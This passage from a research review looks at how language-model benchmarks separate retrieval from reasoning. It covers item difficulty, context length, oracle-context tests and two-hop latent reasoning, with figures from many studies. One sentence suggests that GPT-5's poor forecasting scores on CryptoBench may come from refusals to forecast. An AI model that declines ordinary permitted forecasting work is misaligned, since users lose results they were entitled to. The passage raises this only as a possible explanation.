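With four options and *c* = 0.25, the 12% chance above becomes 34%.

When question difficulties are measured on one scale, researchers can check whether a test has enough questions at each level. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 25 popular benchmarks. In AIME 2024, a 30-question maths competition, the five widest stretches without a question cover half of the difficulty scale. Stratification needs both retrieval and prediction questions at the same level, so it fails in such stretches. If every prediction question were harder than every retrieval question, no reweighting could separate the effect of the task from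 the effect of difficulty.

Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a skewed mix of easy and hard questions can distort the comparison between two models. Suppose the difference between the models' scores changes by at most 5 points for each tenth of the difficulty scale. If the benchmark's questions would have to move by a tenth of the scale on average to match the mix a user cares about, the measured difference is off by at most 5 points. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least a tenth of the scale away from an even spread of difficulty.

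### People and models find different questions hard

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard each question was for models and compared this with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, experts' ratings and the number of steps in the solution. They made the estimates by applying the one-parameter model to answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public record of benchmark results, with more than 4,300 models for each of six main datasets.

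Most of the correlations were weaker than 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Even the better measures were unreliable. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but −0.08 in MATH, a set of competition problems. The MATH result is less surprising given that the leaderboard uses only the problems its designers rated hardest, because any correlation is weaker among questions of similar human difficulty.

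Three well-known models, including Llama 3 70B, got a third-grade science question wrong. It asked what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving, and it fell in the hardest tenth of its dataset. All three models correctly named the class of enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another, a college question that fell in the easiest tenth.

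These two examples fit the idea that models recall better than they infer, because the enzyme question mostly requires knowing a term and the ball question requires applying a rule. But Kordi and colleagues published only six examples, which they chose to illustrate disagreement. Current models are also much stronger than those tested.

Other evidence suggests that human difficulty is a somewhat better guide to how models will perform. *RIDE*, a 2025 study of mathematical reasoning, reports a correlation of −0.52 between human difficulty ratings and models' average accuracy, so models tended to do worse on problems that people rated as harder. In SciPredict, too, models did better on the questions that experts considered feasible.

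Language models' ratings are not a reliable way to find equally hard questions. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had several models rate questions from a large reading and writing test. All struggled to identify the hard questions, and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were.

A question's difficulty can also change when the task stays the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared English questions with their translations. When a maths test was translated into ten other languages, an average of 48% of the questions became significantly harder or easier relative to the rest of the test. A difficulty label from one setting may therefore be wrong in another.

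Kordi and colleagues also trained models on one tenth of the difficulty range at a time. Scores improved mostly on questions of similar difficulty, and training on hard questions often failed to improve scores on easy ones or lowered them. So after such training, a good score at one difficulty level may not mean a good score at another.

### Matching on the models' own answers can hide the gap

Difficulty estimates based on models' answers can hide a real weakness in reasoning. Suppose most models reason badly and fail predictions that people find easy. Under item response theory, those predictions will count as hard and be grouped with hard lookups. Within each group, the models as a whole will then get about the same share of lookups and predictions right, because the groups were formed from those same answers.

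Researchers therefore need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on models, such as human performance, to test whether models in general have a gap. Human experts did about as badly as models on SciPredict, so its results give little sign of a weakness specific to models.

Estimates from models can still show that one model has a larger gap than the others. In the later CryptoBench results, GPT-5 has a gap of about 40 points and the other nine models have gaps of 5 to 23, calculated with question counts derived from the earlier version. GPT-5 ranked second on retrieval but last on both kinds of prediction. Questions that are equally hard for every model cannot explain this drop in rank, but refusals to forecast could.

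The one-parameter model has no way to represent a profile like GPT-5's. It gives each model a single ability, so a model with more ability should have a better chance on every question. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, relax this assumption by placing models and questions on a map. The further a question lies from a model, the lower that model's chance of answering it:

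$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_j - b_i - \text{distance}_{ij}.$$

They applied this to 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of mostly reasoning tasks. Two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug did better on logical deduction.

Some of these differences have little to do with skill. In a navigation task, the map separated the questions whose answer was "yes" from those whose answer was "no". On another task, two versions of the Mistral 7B model had similar overall scores, but one led by about 30 points when the right answer was A and the other led by about 35 when it was C. A bias towards particular answers could also create a gap on yes-or-no forecasts. For example, a model that leans towards "no" would look like a bad forecaster in a month when most of the events happened.

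### When two sources of difficulty rise together

The number of steps in a proof measures difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on people or models. But questions with more steps often have more text too, and a model may fail because of the extra steps or the extra text. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) shows how easily the two effects get mixed up.

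The test consists of 2,400 small programs in Prolog, a language for writing facts and rules. In one example, an employee may use a system if she has completed security training and has approval. Approval requires identity checks, which require other facts. The model has to say whether a conclusion follows from the program. The depth of a problem is the length of its longest chain of rules. At depth 0, the model only has to look up whether the conclusion is among the listed facts. Half the conclusions follow, so guessing scores 50%.

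All eight models scored close to 100% on shallow problems. Beyond depth 10 most scored close to 50%, and the best score at depth 20 was GPT-5.5's 67%. But every rule and fact in the text belongs to the proof, so deeper problems are also longer. The median length rises from 133 tokens (words or pieces of words) at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22.

Depth and length had a correlation of 0.97, which makes their effects hard to separate. In a regression on the results of four models, length had a large effect (a coefficient of −1.48) and depth had a small one that was not statistically significant (−0.15). This does not establish that the models could reason well enough and only struggled with long texts.

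That conclusion would be wrong, because a regression can hardly separate two causes that almost always move together. With a correlation of 0.97, the uncertainty in each coefficient is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 0.97^2}} \approx 4$$

times as large as it would be if depth and length were unrelated.

The researchers then wrote 50 new programs and asked questions at six depths about each one. Because the text stayed the same while the depth changed, the correlation between length and depth fell to almost zero. Both now affected accuracy. An increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds of a right answer by 42% (coefficient −0.54), and an increase of one standard deviation in depth cut them by 30% (−0.36). The table gives the average accuracy of the same four models in both tests.

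| Depth | Original test | Median tokens | Same text at every depth | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

In the original test, the models scored 29 points higher on lookups than on proofs of depth 10. When both used the same text, a gap remained, but it shrank to 17 points. Scores fell by only about 2 points over the first two steps of deduction, so there was no sudden drop where lookup ended and deduction began.

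The second test covers only open models and depths up to 10, so the split between length and depth may differ for stronger models or longer proofs. Its method would also suit other benchmarks. For example, FutureX could include several kinds of question about the same event, which would hold some of the differences between its levels constant.

### Equal drops in percentage points can mean unequal losses

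Even with well-matched questions, percentages can mislead because they cannot go above 100% or below zero. The rows below illustrate this with the one-parameter model. In each row, the questions become harder by the same amount, one logit.

| Score on easier questions | Score on harder questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 7 points |
| 73% | 50% | 23 points |
| 50% | 27% | 23 points |
| 12% | 5% | 7 points |

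Suppose harder questions lower a model's accuracy from 95% to 88% on retrieval and from 50% to 27% on prediction. The two losses are about the same on the logit scale, even though the prediction loss is about three times as large in percentage points. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of social networks, calls this kind of difference a "mechanical" interaction because it comes only from the shape of the logistic curve.

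GPT-5 scored so close to zero on simple predictions in CryptoBench that extra complexity could hardly lower its score. Its gap between retrieval and prediction was much narrower on complex questions, but this doesn't mean that its predictions coped better with complexity. On retrieval, it fell from 58.8% on simple questions to 23.5% on complex ones, a loss of about 1.5 logits if we treat the share of points as a chance of success. The same loss from its 5.6% on simple predictions would leave 1.3%, or less than half a point out of the 30 available, whereas GPT-5 earned two points.

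The floor is higher when a model can guess. In the Prolog test at depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always answered "no". It was right on 91 of the 100 conclusions that did not follow and on at most 3 of the 100 that did, so it scored about 47%, close to what coin-tossing would give. Its written reasoning identified the missing fact in only 11% of those 91 cases. An average near the floor can therefore hide a strong bias, and correct answers can come from bad reasoning.

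Psychologists comparing deficits on two kinds of task have had the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. *Meta-analysis of Face Perception in Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* tests whether people with these disorders have more trouble recognising emotions than other features of faces. The two deficits differed by 0.06 standard deviations on tasks that were nearly too easy and by 0.22 on other tasks, though the change fell just short of statistical significance. Retrieval questions that every model gets right would hide differences between models in the same way.

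### How to test whether difficulty hurts prediction more

To find out whether prediction suffers more than retrieval as questions get harder, researchers need to test for an interaction between the kind of task and its difficulty. They can do this with a regression on the log-odds of each answer being right:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_j + g\,t_i + c\,d_i + h\,t_i d_i + u_i.$$

Here $a_j$ is the model's general ability, $t_i$ is 1 for a prediction and 0 for a lookup, and $d_i$ is an outside measure of the question's difficulty. The coefficient *g* is the gap at a difficulty of zero, and *c* is the effect of difficulty on lookups. If *h* is negative, difficulty hurts predictions more than lookups. The last term, $u_i$, allows for anything else that makes a question unusually hard or easy. Without it, ten models' answers to 16 questions would count as 160 independent pieces of evidence.

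*Mirror symmetry and aging*, a psychology paper, uses a similar regression because averaging right-or-wrong answers can give impossible confidence intervals, such as 65% to 115%. For multiple-choice questions, the formula would also need a guessing rate.

The two tasks should also distinguish strong performers from weak ones equally well. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* checked this before concluding that anxiety affects verbal and spatial memory differently. At the hardest level, where the difference appeared, the two memory tests were about equally difficult and sensitive. CryptoBench would probably not pass this check, because most models scored so low on its prediction tasks.

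It also has too few questions. GPT-5's gap is 36 points wider on simple questions than on complex ones, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly zero to more than 70 points. A useful test would need many more prediction questions at each level, including some easy enough that models often get them right.

An interaction measured in log-odds may still depend on the choice of scale. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* points out that rescaling the scores can create or remove an interaction unless the lines cross. The lines for prediction and lookup would cross if a model did better on easy predictions than on easy lookups but worse on hard predictions than on hard lookups.

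The same rule applies to comparisons between models, where CryptoBench does have a crossing. In both versions of the results, GPT-5 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on retrieval but lost to it on prediction. Any rescaling that preserves the order of scores would preserve this pattern. The pattern is still weak evidence of a difference in reasoning, because the models were only five points apart on prediction in the earlier version.

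## Do models still fail when they are handed every fact they need?

A model may predict wrongly because it lacks a fact or because it reasons badly from the facts it has. An oracle-context test separates these causes by putting all the necessary evidence in the prompt. On difficult web research questions, several models that usually failed when they had to search got more than 90% right when given the evidence. But models still often failed at scientific derivations and tasks with unfamiliar rules when given everything they needed.

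### Finding the evidence and using it

Suppose a model finds the evidence for a question with probability *r*. It then answers correctly with probability *q* if it has the evidence and with probability *g* if it doesn't, by guessing or by recall from weights. Its overall accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,q + (1 - r)\,g.$$

With *r* = 0.8, *q* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.1, accuracy is 0.40 + 0.02 = 42%. If the model found the evidence every time, it would score 50%. If it used the evidence perfectly but found it no more often, it would score 82%, so most of the possible improvement is in reasoning. A model with *r* = 0.3, *q* = 0.9 and the same *g* would gain more from finding evidence more often. Its score would rise from 34% to 90% if it always found the evidence, but only to 37% if it used the evidence perfectly.

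An oracle-context test measures *q*, and a test without documents measures *g*. Researchers can then work out *r* from the model's ordinary score:

$$r = \frac{\text{accuracy} - g}{q - g}.$$

This is an approximation. Agents probably find evidence more often for easy questions, so their chance of success on those questions may be higher than the oracle score. The oracle prompt is also tidier than the pages an agent collects. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026), a study of five open models, treats the oracle score as a reference point rather than a perfect upper limit, partly because the score depends on which passages the researchers select.

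Whether a failure counts as one of finding or using evidence also depends on how a study defines "found". *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a failure of use only if the agent's searches returned documents sufficient to derive the right one. *MemTrace* (2026), which tests systems that give models a long-term memory, checks whether a simple search could have reached the evidence. On questions where it could, the 13 systems still failed 69% to 88% of the time. But when given the evidence directly, the model correctly answered 80% to 84% of those failed questions. Most of the failures therefore came from selecting and presenting the evidence, a step that a two-way split between finding and reasoning can easily misclassify.

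### On web research questions, most of the loss is in finding

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) has 830 questions that take many searches to answer, and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents to search. People checked which documents contain the evidence for each question, so researchers can give a model exactly those documents. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with other models. The table shows accuracy when every model used the same search engine, and when every model was given all the evidence.

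| Model | Searching for the evidence | Given the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6% | 93.9% |

If GPT-4.1 could answer no questions without evidence, the formula gives *r* = 35.4 / 93.5 = 38%, close to the 37% of evidence documents that its searches returned on average. With a simpler keyword search engine, it scored 14.6%, which implies an *r* of 16%, and its searches found about 16% of the documents. This agreement suggests that failed searches explain nearly all of the loss, although the share of documents found is not quite the same as the chance of having enough evidence.

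Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, although it was instructed to use the search tool. When it was given the evidence, the documents for 6% of the questions were too long to fit in its prompt, so some of its remaining errors were not reasoning errors either. By contrast, annotators reviewed every question that GPT-4.1 got wrong with the evidence and confirmed that the documents were sufficient.

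Models had more trouble using the evidence when Lu and colleagues translated the documents but kept the questions in English. With all the evidence supplied, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 90.4% to 77.6% when each question's documents were in a single assigned language, usually not English. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score fell less, from 93.9% to 89.2%. Translation errors may explain part of these drops, though expert reviewers rated the translations above 4 out of 5 on average in every language.

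Much smaller models can fail even to extract an answer from a passage. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters received each question with a passage containing the answer. It correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer from its weights alone. In 61% of its failures, its reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

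The high scores in the table are for retrieval tasks, in which the model has to match several clues to the right person or event. The answer usually appears somewhere in the evidence, so the model doesn't have to infer anything new.

### Scientific problems with the documents supplied

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) introduced DeR2, a benchmark that requires such a step. Doctoral students wrote its problems from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. For each problem, they listed the concepts needed to solve it, such as theorems and formulas, and assembled a fixed set of documents, 6.5 on average. Some documents explain the concepts, while others cover the same topic but don't help. None states the answer. The researchers tested 14 models without web access under four conditions.

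| What the model received with the problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 55.9% |
| Relevant and irrelevant documents | 51.2% |
| Relevant documents only | 62.9% |
| The list of concepts, without documents | 75.4% |

Removing the irrelevant documents raised the average by about 12 points, and replacing the relevant documents with the list of concepts raised it by about 12 more. The models still got a quarter of the problems wrong when they had every concept they needed. Accuracy also fell as the number of required concepts grew, even when the models had the list.

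Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with none. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 64.2% to 53.7%, while GPT-5.2, which had the highest score in every condition, improved from 65.8% to 71.1%. The researchers suggest that the documents lead a model to abandon a workable line of reasoning from memory without building a reliable new one from the text.

They also found that models could name the right concept but fail to carry it out as a procedure. When a problem required running an algorithm step by step or applying a theorem to a particular case, the model would restate the definition and then fall back on a familiar rule of thumb, reaching a plausible but wrong conclusion. Recognising a concept is therefore poor evidence that a model can use it.

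It is less clear how common this error is. Another language model, Doubao Seed 1.6, classified a sample of wrong answers from five of the models. When the models had the list of concepts, it recorded an average per model of 9.2 cases of a missing core concept, 8.4 errors in the reasoning process, and 3.8 misunderstood or misused concepts. The paper describes the remaining errors as mainly procedural, but every core concept was on the list, so these counts suggest that models left out a listed concept about as often as they reasoned badly.

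The way the problems were selected makes the scores hard to generalise. The students tested each problem on a model such as DeepSeek-R1, which had to fail three times without the concepts. With the concepts, it generally had to succeed at least once and fail at least once in three attempts. This removed problems that became easy once the concepts were known, so the 75.4% understates how well models use concepts on scientific problems in general. The models tested later solved more than half of the selected problems with no help, so the selection didn't exclude problems they already knew enough to solve.

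The researchers also cut the middle out of any text longer than 30,000 characters. Many research papers are longer than that, so some of the loss between the list of concepts and the relevant documents could come from passages that the models never received.

### Applying rules that the model has never seen

CL-bench, on which models averaged 17.2%, is also an oracle-context test, because each prompt contains all the new material the task requires. Dou and colleagues found a success rate below 1% without that material, so *g* is close to zero and the score measures almost only *q*. A later study, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), examined 17,502 of the benchmark's requirements. It traced 95.5% to the task or its context and found only 0.4% that a model could not have derived. Missing information therefore explains very few of the failures.

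Strict marking explains more of the failures. A solution counts only if it passes every item in its rubric, which has about 17 items on average. If a model had a 92% chance of passing each item independently, it would pass all 17 only 24% of the time, close to the best model's pass rate of 23.7%. Some items concern presentation, and 35% of GPT-5.1's failed solutions contained a formatting error.

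Ignoring or misusing the context was a bigger problem than formatting. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures and misused something in 62% (a solution can do both). Stronger models tended to ignore less, but each of the ten models misused something in 60% to 66% of its failures. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to override the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the workflow it offered instead left out a request for airspace clearance, which the manual it had been given required.

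Two groups of legal tasks come close to comparing lookup with inference within one subject. In one group, ten models had to find explicit provisions in a set of rules and apply them. All ten solved more than 29% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. In the other group, they had to weigh the evidence in a case and advise a client, and Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower. The groups used different material, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison using the same documents.

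A true oracle test is impossible for forecasts, because nobody can list all the evidence that bears on a future event. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) compared six agent set-ups on 345 pastcasting questions. Access to evidence from before the forecast date improved accuracy more than any other factor tested, but the agents still struggled to turn sound evidence into calibrated probabilities. In SciPredict, where the evidence is easier to define, giving models the experts' background facts raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

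### Does a long input do harm by itself?

Giving a model every fact it needs usually requires a long prompt. If length alone makes models reason worse, an oracle-context test with many documents will underestimate how well they could use the same facts in a short prompt.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested this by putting the facts of a short problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

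To remove the distraction, they then replaced the essays with blank spaces, but the scores of both small open models, Llama and Mistral, still fell on every task. In one example, 25,000 spaces separated the facts from the question. The model correctly restated that x1 is 100 and that x2 equals x1, and concluded that x2 is therefore 100. It then wrote that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2. Finally, the researchers hid the filler with a mask, so that the model could use only the facts and the question but still treated them as far apart. With 30,000 hidden tokens, Llama's accuracy on the general-knowledge problems dropped from 62.8% to 41.7%.

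These experiments rule out the explanation that the open models could not read the facts at that distance. But the models recited the facts in a separate test, so they may not have retrieved them while solving the problem. Results for commercial models are mixed. With the extra spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on simple sums and up to 8.5 points on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 did better on school maths. The researchers could not run the recitation test on the commercial models because those models sometimes refused to recite long inputs.

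Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that what fills the prompt matters far more than how long it is, at least for retrieval. In Liu's test, a model has to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." The rest of the prompt is either neutral text or sentences of the same form. The argument rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when producing the next one. The share of attention that goes to the evidence is

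$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}},$$

where $s^*$ is the evidence's relevance score and $s_j$ are the scores of everything else. Suppose the evidence has a weight $e^{s^*}$ of 1,000. A thousand neutral tokens with a weight of 0.1 each reduce its share only to 91%. A single rival sentence with the same weight as the evidence cuts it to 50%.

The results fit this account. Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, but its accuracy fell to 11% to 21% with competing sentences. Across five small models, the share of attention on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained at most 8%.

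Most of the loss came from sentences that gave the same river a different code. If a prompt contains two codes and nothing marks one as correct, even a perfect reader has only an even chance of giving the expected answer. Some of the loss from competing sentences therefore comes from ambiguity in the question rather than a failure to find the evidence.

Liu's criticism of the mask is more damaging to the claim about length. Liu repeated the masking experiment on general-knowledge questions with two other models and also found losses, of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. But in the code-finding task, masking neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Such long gaps between positions never occur in training, so the mask itself may lower the score. Blank spaces are also a poor control. On general-knowledge questions, the same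 model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same length of blank space.

Liu's experiments show that neutral text mostly doesn't interfere with simple lookups in small models. Liu acknowledges that length might still hurt reasoning. The experiments can't rule this out because the general-knowledge test with visible text stops at about 4,000 tokens.

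*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) provides better evidence on that question, because it put a long extract from Shakespeare before a complete problem, so the model had nothing to find. On 400 olympiad-level maths problems, all five models scored 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points lower with the extract than without it. The model gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0% and wrote less than half as much reasoning. The models whose reasoning the researchers read weren't confused by the extract, and at most remarked briefly that it was irrelevant. They mainly checked their work less. The researchers also removed the last 64 tokens of a model's reasoning and let it continue. It stopped within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases with the problem alone and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of extra text.

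Extra text can therefore weaken reasoning even when it doesn't compete with the evidence. Misleading text does further harm. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), a small fraction of misleading documents caused most of the damage, and removing them helped substantially only when almost none were left. Ordinary filtering helped mainly by shortening the prompt. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that when a test shortens prompts, cutting necessary evidence along with irrelevant text can hide the benefit of the shorter prompt.

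Newer models may lose less accuracy as prompts get longer. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over long descriptions of networks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% whether the prompt had 200,000 or 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The test could have missed a moderate effect, however. GPT-5.6 Luna already failed more than half the time at the shortest length, so the added text can't explain most of its errors.

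Du and colleagues also tested a simple remedy, in which the model copies out the relevant facts and then solves the problem from that copy alone in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on an established long-document test. The method works only if the model can tell, before it starts to reason, which facts it will need.

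### Reasoning can spoil a later lookup

A model often has to reason before it knows which fact it needs. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, found that models are then much worse at retrieving the fact from the prompt. They gave models a list of at least several hundred numbered entries, each with a random string of characters. In one version of the task, the model had to report the string for a given number. In the other, it first had to solve a maths problem whose answer was the number. The table shows average accuracy for prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

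| Model | Direct lookup | Lookup after reasoning | After reasoning, with the start of the entry supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking) | 72.9% | 53.4% | 52.5% |

The last column comes from a follow-up test that used only cases where the model had solved the maths. The researchers interrupted the model when it began to look for the entry and inserted the right number exactly as it appeared in the table, so the model only had to copy the string that followed. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out that it needed entry 2880 but gave the wrong string. It gave the same wrong string again with "2880," already written for it.

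Whitecross and Rahimi call this problem "lost-in-thought" and suggest that the text generated during reasoning interferes with copying. The amount of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote less when it had to solve the maths problem than in the direct version, yet its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 32.0%. Some of its failures came from skipping the lookup, which it attempted in only 41% of the cases where its maths was right.

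*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that when prompts contained misleading documents, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks. Without those documents, longer reasoning helped on two of them. The researchers sorted five answers to each question by length, so harder questions producing longer answers can't explain the result. However, a model may also write more because it has already gone wrong.

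RecaLLM is a pair of models that Whitecross and Rahimi trained to pause while reasoning and quote from the prompt. While a model is quoting, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage in the prompt or in the model's own earlier text, so it cannot make up a quotation, but it can still quote the wrong passage. On lookups after reasoning, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B improved from 23.0% to 97.6% with shorter prompts and from 7.5% to 86.3% with longer ones. Its training included this kind of task, but its average on RULER, a separate long-document benchmark, also rose from 81.8% to 92.8%. However, the version based on Llama got worse at summarizing long texts, with its score falling from 39.2 to 31.0.

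## Why can a model state a fact that it cannot use?

A model can fail to use a fact in its prompt while it reasons. Facts stored in the weights pose a different problem, because the model has to recall each one at the right point in its computation. It may correctly state who performed a song and whom that performer married, yet fail when asked for the spouse of the song's performer.

A two-hop question joins two facts in this way. Some wrong answers only show that the model didn't know one of the facts. Researchers can remove those cases by counting only the questions for which the model gets both facts right when asked about them separately. The share of these that it still gets wrong is the compositionality gap:

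$$\text{compositionality gap} = 1 - P(\text{two-hop answer right} \mid \text{both facts right}).$$

Press and colleagues introduced the term. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites their work among the evidence that models often fail two-hop questions when they have to answer immediately, even though they know both facts.

A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined the facts, either. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" just because her name and that country often appear together in text. They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

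### Following a two-hop question through the layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B). Each layer updates the list, partly by drawing on earlier tokens and partly by adding associations stored in its weights. The layers run in a fixed order, so layer 12's output can reach layer 13 but not layer 5.

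In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced how six open models processed prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied a layer's list of numbers into a second prompt, which led the model to describe the person or thing the numbers represented. If the model wrote "John Lennon", that layer had already identified the performer. The table shows the average layer at which each stage first appeared in Llama 3 8B. The wrong answers come only from questions where the model knew both facts separately.

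| Stage | When the answer was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The performer is readable at "Imagine" | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Key information moves to the last word, "is" | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| The spouse is readable at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answered correctly, the stages came in the expected order. When it failed, it identified the performer about three layers later than in the correct cases, after information had already moved to the last word.

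Suppose a model stores the fact that Lennon married Yoko Ono in layers 5 to 10. If a question names Lennon, his name is available from the first layer and the model can use the fact. If the model has to infer the name and does so at layer 9, it can still use the fact. If it infers the name at layer 12, it has already passed the layers that store the fact and can't use it unless a later layer stores it too.

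To test this account, Biran and colleagues copied the list of numbers from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This "back-patching" gives the model a second pass through layers it has already used. Back-patching corrected the answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and on which word they patched.

Those rates are best-case figures, because a case counted as rescued if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 combinations. The right answer may often be among a model's next-best guesses, so some patches could have made it the top answer by luck. As Biran and colleagues acknowledge, back-patching isn't practical for answering questions unless someone can choose the layers in advance.

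The delay was also less regular than the Llama 3 8B figures suggest. In two of the six models, the intermediate answer, such as the performer, appeared slightly earlier in the failed cases than in the successful ones. The researchers could read this answer in 41% to 78% of failures, so the first step had often worked.

### Storing the facts in the right order did not help

Balesni and colleagues tested the explanation by teaching models new facts. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the two-hop question, to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, the models learned only the separate facts and had to answer the two-hop question in the test.

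All four models learned the separate facts and mostly combined them correctly when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Storage order alone can't explain a result that low. If the models stored the facts in random layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, and accuracy should be about 50%. The researchers nevertheless forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only the lower layers on the first facts and only the middle layers on the second. Accuracy without written steps stayed at chance. Rewarding the model for working out the intermediate person in a particular layer also failed.

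However, models could answer without written steps when one of the two facts came from their original training. After learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Models also succeeded when both new facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. The intermediate link may need to be well established in the weights. Python appears in an enormous amount of text, while Hay appears only as Russ's wife and a native of Showing.

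So the total failure with new facts may be partly a product of fine-tuning, and it does not show that models cannot combine separately learned facts. Having too few remaining layers could still explain some failures on ordinary facts, but Balesni and colleagues' results show there is at least one other cause.

### What writing out the steps changes

When a model writes "John Lennon", the name becomes part of its input and passes through every layer, so the second lookup can use all of them. This turns a two-hop question into two simple ones, each of which the model could already answer.

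It is well established that writing down the intermediate answer helps models with two-hop questions. The role of longer written reasoning is less clear, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled".

Newer models have also improved at answering without writing out steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from facts that models already know, such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. The questions have many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right. The table shows results for two later models, with and without filler, which in this study was counting from 1 to 300 after the question.

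| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model still did some hidden reasoning.

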